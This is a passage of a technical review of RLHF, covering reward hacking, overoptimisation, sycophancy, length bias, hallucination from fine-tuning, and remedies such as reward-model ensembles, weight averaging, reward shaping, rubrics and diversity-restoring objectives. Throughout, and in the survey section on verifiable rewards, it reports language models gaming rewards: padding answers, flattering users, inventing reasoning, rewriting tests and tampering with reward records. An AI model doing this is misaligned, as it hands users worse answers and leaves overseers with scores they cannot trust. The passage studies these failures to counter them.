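With noisy labels, answers can start getting worse sooner. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that in the *AlpacaFarm* experiments with 25% of the labels flipped, answers got worse when N was above 16. A second round at N = 16 would be well past that point.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, make the link to RLHF exact. In their setup, people pick one of K outputs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to K options, and the next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales. After t rounds, this gives the ideal RLHF policy with β = 1/t, although the training never uses a reward directly. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1,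 where the effective number of jokes in the four-joke example fell from 3.6 to 2.1. As rounds continue indefinitely, the reward approaches its maximum and its variance falls to zero.

Keeping some of the original data in the mix limits the drift. If there are λ picked examples for every original one, and λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

−log[1 − λ(K − 1)]

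With K = 4 and one selected example for every ten originals, this limit is 0.36 nats, no matter how many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator by keeping pictures that a classifier could label with confidence. The reward didn't specify any type of picture, but some types became much more common than others. When the training data contained two real images for every selected one, the proportions stayed roughly even.

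In *SuperHF*, an early example with language models, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, typically 16, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that the reward model scored highest. Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards in the comparison but gave nearly identical answers. Some of the trained models added irrelevant platitudes to every answer or invented messages about working in a technology company's support team. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.35 kept the answers about as varied as before training but slightly lowered the reward. This was a forward KL penalty, unlike the usual one in RLHF.

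The supervised loss had practical advantages over PPO. In a search over training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and none of the *SuperHF* runs did. Starting from the same instruction-tuned model, *SuperHF* improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, while PPO made it worse. But the supervised loss did not prevent overoptimisation. Starting from plain LLaMA, *SuperHF* raised the reward, yet GPT-4 rated the resulting model below simple SFT baselines.

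A more recent case uses verifiable rewards. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled four answers to each maths problem and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. With PPO-style clipping and a correction for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the policy, it reached 56.1%, almost equal to GRPO's 56.3%. This version learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. Its progress then slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

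Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help keep a model exploring. *Aletheia* (2026), on training models to check code, also found this kind of training unstable without wrong answers to learn from. Both results show that SFT on selected answers can narrow a policy faster than reinforcement learning does. Neither shows hacking of a learned reward model, because the reward was a check for correctness.

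### Style without knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, using about 87,000 examples collected from public sources. Crowdworkers rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the results on tests of knowledge were less favorable. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
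|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad set of ChatGPT answers | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 synthetic questions similar to the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Adding more of the broad data didn't close the gap, whereas starting from a larger base model helped a good deal.

When asked how two reinforcement learning algorithms differ, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. It probably learned style better than facts because nearly every training example teaches the same format and tone, while a given fact may appear in only one. The raters mostly lacked the expertise or time to check the content. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing by rewarding whatever persuades raters. The imitation model's wrong answers became convincing without any reward, because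 it had copied the style of ChatGPT, a more accurate model.

The drop in accuracy probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, and Natural Questions requires short, exact answers. The stronger evidence is that broad imitation did not improve results on any benchmark they tried, including those for coding and general knowledge. Imitation did transfer some of ChatGPT's desirable behavior, since the imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models.

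### Training on unfamiliar facts

An example answer may state a fact that the base model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how training on such answers affects the facts the model already knows. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on other questions.

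| Training data | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| All unknown, tested only on facts the base model knew best | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The best stopping point was after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, removing the unknown examples hardly changed the results. Accuracy fell as the model learned them, by about 0.8 points in a linear fit for every tenth of the dataset that consisted of newly learned unknown facts.

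Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy was the same after 50 passes. Compared with a model that always answered, wrong answers at the best stopping point fell from 57% to 22% of the whole test, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts mostly interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model which countries a million invented places were in. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the names were random codes, it fell by at most 4 points, although the model had learned the codes' countries just as completely. Another explanation is that training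 on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, but a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm with both kinds of name. The test doesn't fully exclude guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code. But the internal representations of real places also shifted about twice as much with the realistic names, which fits the interference explanation.

The remedy resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. In their main experiment, this cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

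Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of known and new facts within each type matters more than the overall share of new facts. They used invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When every training example of one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy if they were the only examples of their type. Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy.

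In real instruction data, one answer can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. *Stick to What You Know* varied the share of known claims in the example answers used to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model, then asked the model to write 500 biographies.

| Known claims in the examples | Supported claims, share | Supported claims, number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
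| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Almost all of the improvement came between 50% and 100%, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. Much of the improvement also came with refusals, and the model gave fewer correct facts in total.

SFT can't correct a false claim the model makes up, because training never evaluates the model's own answers. Later training stages can help. On the same biography test, the share of supported claims from OLMo 3's Instruct model rose from 31% after SFT to 46% after DPO and 52% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Although refusals rose from 9 to 229, the total number of supported claims also rose slightly.

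### OpenAI's goblins

A habit can also pass back and forth between reward training and SFT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. With GPT-5.4, the company traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

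OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs with those words. This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion.

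OpenAI thinks SFT may have reinforced the habit, because some of the rewarded answers contained creature words and the company reuses model outputs as SFT data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A made-up example shows how such a loop can grow. Suppose 1% of answers mention goblins, each generation's reward training triples the odds, and SFT passes the new rate on to the next model unchanged. The share then rises to 3%, 8% and 21% over three generations. Reward training causes all of the increase, but without SFT the next model might have started again from 1%.

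OpenAI didn't train a version without the reused outputs, so SFT's share of the effect is unknown. Reinforcement learning alone could have spread the habit beyond the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which would fit transmission through SFT data. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

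## What reduces reward hacking, and how well?

OpenAI dealt with its models' goblin habit by removing the reward that had favoured it, which it could do only after someone had noticed the habit. The remedies in earlier sections for padding, flattery and false claims also target known faults. More general countermeasures try to limit reward hacking regardless of which feature the policy exploits. They change the reward model, how training optimises against it, or the kind of reward used.

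### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds each make some errors of their own, so an answer that one model overrates may get an ordinary score from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

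Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 3, 3 and 0 and another answer scores of 2, 2 and 2. Both answers average 2, so they tie under the mean. Under the minimum rule, the second answer wins by 2 to 0. The variance of the first answer's scores is 2, so with λ = 0.5 the variance rule lowers its score to 1, and the second answer wins again with 2. But if the two scores of 3 are right and the 0 is the mistake, both rules reject the better answer.

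Taking the minimum also makes sense only if the models use the same scale. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fix a model's zero point, which can vary even between prompts. If one model scored every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum, and the other models would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

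Coste's team followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Each ensemble had five reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to add noise. With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

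Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The minimum and variance rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. This supports the proposed mechanism, since the policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that got high scores from only some of the models.

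### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Each member's score for an answer can be written as

score = true quality + shared error + the member's own error

Averaging M reward models in an ensemble divides the variance of their individual errors by M if those errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. Suppose three models each add 2 points for length to a padded answer whose true quality is 1. All three score it 3, so under all the rules for combining scores it beats an unpadded answer that they all score 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

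Eisenstein's team tested whether reward models trained on human preferences make the same errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

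Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, the summaries they selected beat ordinary SFT summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times to gain a few percentage points.

Even these ensembles failed to prevent several hacks. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after RLHF with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training comparisons, to answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement among the models would then give false reassurance.

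These results are less favourable than Coste's, and Eisenstein's team also found the minimum rule generally worse than the alternatives. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. In Coste's experiment, the gold model had supplied the training labels, so any bias towards lists in that model would have counted as quality. Eisenstein's team saw more reward hacking when they switched from a judge trained on the same preference data to one that was not.

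### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' weights into a single network. Averaging works only because all the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close enough that a network with weights between theirs also performs well.

Weight averaging also suppresses rare features more than averaging the scores of an ensemble does. In a simplified model with two layers, a feature matters only if both layers use it. If a proportion p of the training runs learn the feature, averaging the scores scales its effect by p, but averaging the weights scales it by p². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its effect, and one that 20% learn keeps 4%. Peculiarities of single runs, such as memorised labelling mistakes, nearly vanish. In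 an experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than an ensemble did. By the same formula, a feature that every run learns keeps its full effect, so weight averaging shouldn't be expected to remove a bias towards longer responses that all the runs share.

On Reddit summaries, a policy trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same large language model that labelled the training data, so this test can't reveal errors in the labels. Averaging also delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Averaging ten models instead of six kept quality up for longer but did not raise its peak.

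### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Ensembles are meant to handle answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Developers can also add such answers to the data by asking people to compare the policy's current answers, then retraining the reward model on their choices.

The earlier example with three answers shows why this should help. Only about 4% of random pairs from the reference model contain both the overrated answer and a different one. Once training had raised the overrated answer's share to 23%, such pairs would make up 35% of a new sample, and raters would have many chances to mark it down. At a share of 86%, the proportion falls to 24%, because most pairs now contain the overrated answer twice. It is therefore better to collect new labels before the policy has narrowed too far.

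The argument for retraining reward models on new labels is stronger than the evidence for it. Ramé and colleagues accept that new labels make a reward model more reliable, but point to the continuous cost of annotation and computing. Coste's team left open whether ensembles would still help if developers regularly retrained the reward models. New labels also don't correct mistakes that raters make consistently, because raters who missed a persuasive falsehood in the first round will probably miss it in the second.

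### Removing a known bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tested whether better data had solved these problems in five public reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Besides the length biases described earlier, they found a strong bias toward confident wording. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one.

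To test for sycophancy, researchers kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. One model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured correct suggestions 99.6% of the time but also favoured wrong ones 58% of the time, which means that much of its apparent accuracy came from agreeing with the user.

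Their correction works inside the reward model. Just before it gives a score, the network represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over many verbose answers and over concise answers to the same questions, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They scale this direction to length 1, call it p, and remove it from every answer:

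corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Suppose h had only two numbers, the first representing length, and the reward was half the first number plus the second. A verbose answer with h = (3, 4) would score 5.5, and a concise one with h = (1, 4.5) would score 5.0. Without the first number, the concise answer would score higher, at 4.5 to the verbose answer's 4.0.

The correction needs few examples and no retraining. It reduced the biases for length and confident wording and, in some models, a preference for options in certain positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when all the corrections were applied together. The corrected reward models were only slightly better at picking the best of 64 solutions to school maths problems, with 62.8% of their choices correct, up from 62.1%.

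The method worked less well on sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to favour answers that agreed with mistaken users, but it also made them less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so the reward models appear to represent it together with useful information. Shapira and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem by applying only to agreement with false beliefs, but it requires a way to recognise those beliefs.

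### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Removing one bias leaves the policy with the same incentive to raise its score by other means. Lamparth and colleagues call the result bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
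| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so RLHF alone did not cause the changes. Hedging takes up words and tends to lower reward model scores, so it is an obvious thing to cut. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers but missed the harm.

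Other biases may be linked in the same way. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who described personal conflicts and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophancy, although the training experiment found no significant change in it.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth's team prove that no such test can rule out bias substitution. Their proof uses one corrected reward model, one test set and four different reference models. The test results are identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer. After optimisation, however, two of the policies have improved and two have become worse, and one in each pair has picked up a new bias. The outcomes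 differ because each policy ends up producing different answers, and the test set doesn't show which answers those are.

One published length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four newer reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The method from Fein's team did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

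Developers should test a correction on the answers of an optimised policy. They should run best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two different reference models, and measure quality, length, confidence and sycophancy together. The team reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it removed a bias without creating another. Even the recommended test covers only the biases the developer chooses to measure.

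### Limiting the reward

Countermeasures applied during optimisation limit how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but don't correct them. The KL penalty is the standard example, although Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Another option is to cap the reward, because extreme scores are the most likely to be wrong.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward r with

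σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. The first three points of lead over the reference answer add 0.45 to this reward, and the next three add only about 0.05.

The team compared several methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO for one pass through the data. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, chose between each policy's answers and the SFT model's.

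| Reward used in PPO | Win rate over SFT, corrected for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50% | 899 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN's quality score | 0% | 3,672 |
| Reward clipped around its average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Averaged reward-model weights | 61% | 1,073 |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67% | 1,159 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 71% | 1,207 |

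ODIN's quality score is designed to ignore length, but the policy's answers still became four times as long. A fixed ceiling on the reward helped in a separate run, but clipping the reward around its average did not, perhaps because the average rises as the policy's rewards do.

The table exaggerates the differences between methods because it compares them all after the same amount of training, by which time several of the policies had collapsed. It therefore measures how well each method holds up under excessive training rather than how good its best checkpoint was.

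The function σ also never changes which of two answers scores higher. If the reward model gives a bad answer the highest score, that answer still scores highest after σ is applied, and a policy optimized hard enough will eventually reach it. Some of the benefit may instead come from steadier training. A bounded reward is easier for PPO's value model to predict, and Fu and colleagues saw a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no value model.

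### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint before quality declines. It adds no overhead to training, but it can't improve on the best quality that training reaches. Developers also need a way to tell when quality has peaked, and the ordinary training reward doesn't show this. With the bounded reward, Fu's team found that the win rate was still high when the training reward began to level off, so developers can stop at that point. Performance also stayed good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

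Averaging results across prompts can hide early reward hacking. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints of small models similar in size to GPT-2. In 3 of 12 training settings, answers to some prompts showed reward hacking although the checkpoint averages did not.

The study sorts each change by which way two scores move, one from the reward model and one from a Claude model acting as the main judge. The last three columns count changes in one run without a KL penalty and two runs that also penalised uncertainty.

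| Reward model | Main judge | Label | Plain PPO | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 | 27 | 19 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 | 28 | 27 |

Each run had 256 changes, and in the rest at least one score stayed the same. Optimisation collapse means that training made the answers worse by every measure, which is different from mode collapse. It is useful to separate it from reward hacking because a better reward model might fix reward hacking but wouldn't fix unstable training. Evaluator gaming is a separate label for cases where the scores from the Claude judge and a second judge from OpenAI move in opposite directions. In those cases an apparent improvement may reflect only one judge's preferences.

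Abahana measured uncertainty by scoring each answer four times, each time randomly switching off 10% of the connections in the reward model's final part. The training reward was the usual score minus a multiple of the spread among the four scores. This method takes less computation than an ensemble, but Eisenstein's team warn that, like an ensemble, it may fail to detect uncertainty far from the training data.

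The rate of reward hacking fell from 14.5% of changes to 11.3% with the weak penalty and 10.9% with the strong one, but the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. Disagreement between the judges fell from 9.4% to 5.1% with the weak penalty and 3.9% with the strong one. Both scores also improved in fewer cases with the strong penalty.

The labels may be very noisy. Under plain PPO, the four combinations of the two scores rising or falling occurred 26, 37, 27 and 30 times, which is close to what random movement would produce. DPO and SFT showed no reward hacking, but neither score moved in 418 of their 512 comparisons, so that result is little evidence of their safety. The study is more useful for sorting failures than as evidence that the penalty works.

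Abahana also trained a simple model to predict reward hacking before it happened. It caught 79% of the cases in the test data, but five in six of its warnings were false alarms. The test data came from the same prompts and training runs as the data it was trained on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

If reward hacking comes from a reward model's errors, developers can replace the model with a verifiable reward on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths and code. This reward has no learned bias towards long or flattering answers, but it measures only what the program checks.

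In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe several ways to exploit the gap. A model can guess the final answer and invent the reasoning, since the check ignores the steps. A model with tools may rewrite the tests or tamper with the records that software uses to compute the reward. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which the reward covered only the two easiest tests, is a milder example.

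More thorough tests would reduce this problem for code, but not for medical advice or essays, which no program can mark as right or wrong.

### Written rubrics

For such questions, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria such as "mentions the risk of bleeding". A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers can read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

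In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways rubric-based training can fail. The judge may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models then checked the judge's scores.

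To measure the judge's errors, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated the share where the whole panel rejected that credit. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, for instance by naming a drug when the criterion required the drug and its dose.

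A stronger judge therefore greatly reduces the first problem, but it costs more. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Rubrics also provide a new signal for early stopping. The researchers let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. A small gap means the policy has learned to answer as if the rubric were in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose and widened as they fell (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, even when quality had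 already fallen.

Incomplete rubrics remained a problem even with the strong judge. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what people and models tend to write in rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric has nine points for facts to mention and one for accuracy. An answer that adds two of the facts and one false claim gains two points and loses one, so its reward rises. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Their evidence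 is a correlation, and they did not test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

Researchers have begun to work on both problems. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can see exactly when a policy starts to exploit them and test methods for detecting the exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list that the policy optimises against keeps changing. This makes it harder to tailor answers to particular criteria, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts, and developers could combine the two methods.

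## What restores variety, and at what cost?

Neither a better reward model nor a higher KL coefficient reliably restores variety. Some researchers therefore change the training objective, while others change how they sample from the trained model or how they prompt it. Both approaches can make the answers worse.

### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that the usual RLHF target is often narrow, propose a target in which all good answers are equally likely. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes only the rewards. Under the ideal RLHF policy, answers a and b have the same probability when

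r(a) + β log π_ref(a) = r(b) + β log π_ref(b)

An answer that the reference model rarely gives therefore needs a higher reward to become as likely as a common one. MARA supplies the difference, one batch of sampled answers at a time:

1. Count an answer as good if its reward is at least a threshold τ.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference model gives the highest probability. This is the anchor, z.
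3. Change the reward of each good answer y to r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave all other rewards alone and train as usual.

In the four-joke example with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, all four jokes are good, and joke A is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1.0. D is a quarter as likely as A under the reference model, so its reward rises from 0.7 to 1.0 + 0.1 · log 4 = 1.14. The ideal policy then tells each joke 25% of the time, instead of 74% for A, 20% for B, 5% for C and 1% for D. With τ = 0.85, only A and B are good. Each is told 48% of the time, and C and D together about 4%.

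MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold. That makes sense when the reward is a reliable check but is risky with a learned reward model. In the earlier example with one rare, overrated answer, MARA with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5 would give that answer 46% of the probability instead of 9%. Average quality would be 0.65, lower than before training, instead of 0.82.

MARA worked well on the task of outputting either 1 or 2. Ordinary training nearly always ended with a single number, but many MARA runs gave both about equally often and still learned the required format. For open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and scored its answers to new prompts with a second reward model. MARA ran on top of an algorithm similar to RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO.

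| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 4.0 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

Quality improved, but the evidence on variety is mixed. Embedding distance stayed below its original level, and the small rise in distinct answers with the reverse KL penalty is within the margin of error. Ordinary training had removed few kinds of answers, so there was little to restore.

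Sinha and colleagues suggest dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. The four jokes would have probabilities of 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, so the better ones would still be slightly more likely.

### Favouring rare answers that are also good

Developers who build DPO pairs with a reward model often sample several answers to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs a rare good answer with a common bad one. Its method, DivPO, has a setting, ρ, that controls how much of the reward range counts as good or bad. In this made-up example, a model has suggested six names for a bakery and ρ is 30%.

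| Name | Reward | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crumb | 9.0 | 40% | good |
| Golden Crust | 8.5 | 20% | good |
| Proof | 7.5 | 3% | good |
| The Bakery | 5.0 | 15% | neither |
| Bread Shop | 2.0 | 12% | bad |
| Loafsworth Nine | 1.0 | 1% | bad |

The rewards span 8 points, and 30% of that is 2.4. Names within 2.4 points of the highest reward count as good (6.6 or above), and those within 2.4 points of the lowest count as bad (3.4 or below). Ordinary DPO would prefer "Crumb" to "Loafsworth Nine", which reinforces a name the model already suggests too often. DivPO uses the same loss but prefers the least likely good name, "Proof", to the most likely bad one, "Bread Shop". Developers can also measure rarity by word frequency or with an AI judge.

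In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Variety here is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. In online training, the model generates new pairs as it learns.

| Training | Variety | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.141 |
| SFT on valid outputs | 17% | 0.142 |
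| DPO | 20% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 9% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54% | 0.141 |

DivPO more than doubled variety with almost no loss of quality. But training and testing used the same single prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the variety carries over to other prompts.

In a second test, the model listed five keywords for each new story title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists contained 75% more distinct words than DPO's but scored 6% lower on quality. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from the keywords. At ρ = 20%, the stories from DivPO's keywords had 784 distinct words and a quality score of 0.160. Using neither method gave 766 distinct words and a score of 0.161, and DPO gave 708 and 0.164. For full stories, DivPO's main benefit was therefore avoiding the loss of variety that DPO caused, and it gave up DPO's small gain in quality.

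Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier decides which answers mean the same thing. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. A "bug" joke with a quality of 0.9 then earns 0.6, less than a more original joke with a quality of 0.7, which earns 0.7.

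DARLING is one of the few training methods for restoring variety that researchers have tested on a model with 70 billion parameters. The win rates in the table are from AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Training | Llama 8B: win rate | Llama 8B: distinct answers | Llama 70B: win rate | Llama 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.3 | 44.6% | 3.0 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.1 | 73.3% | 2.3 |
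| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 | 80.4% | 4.3 |

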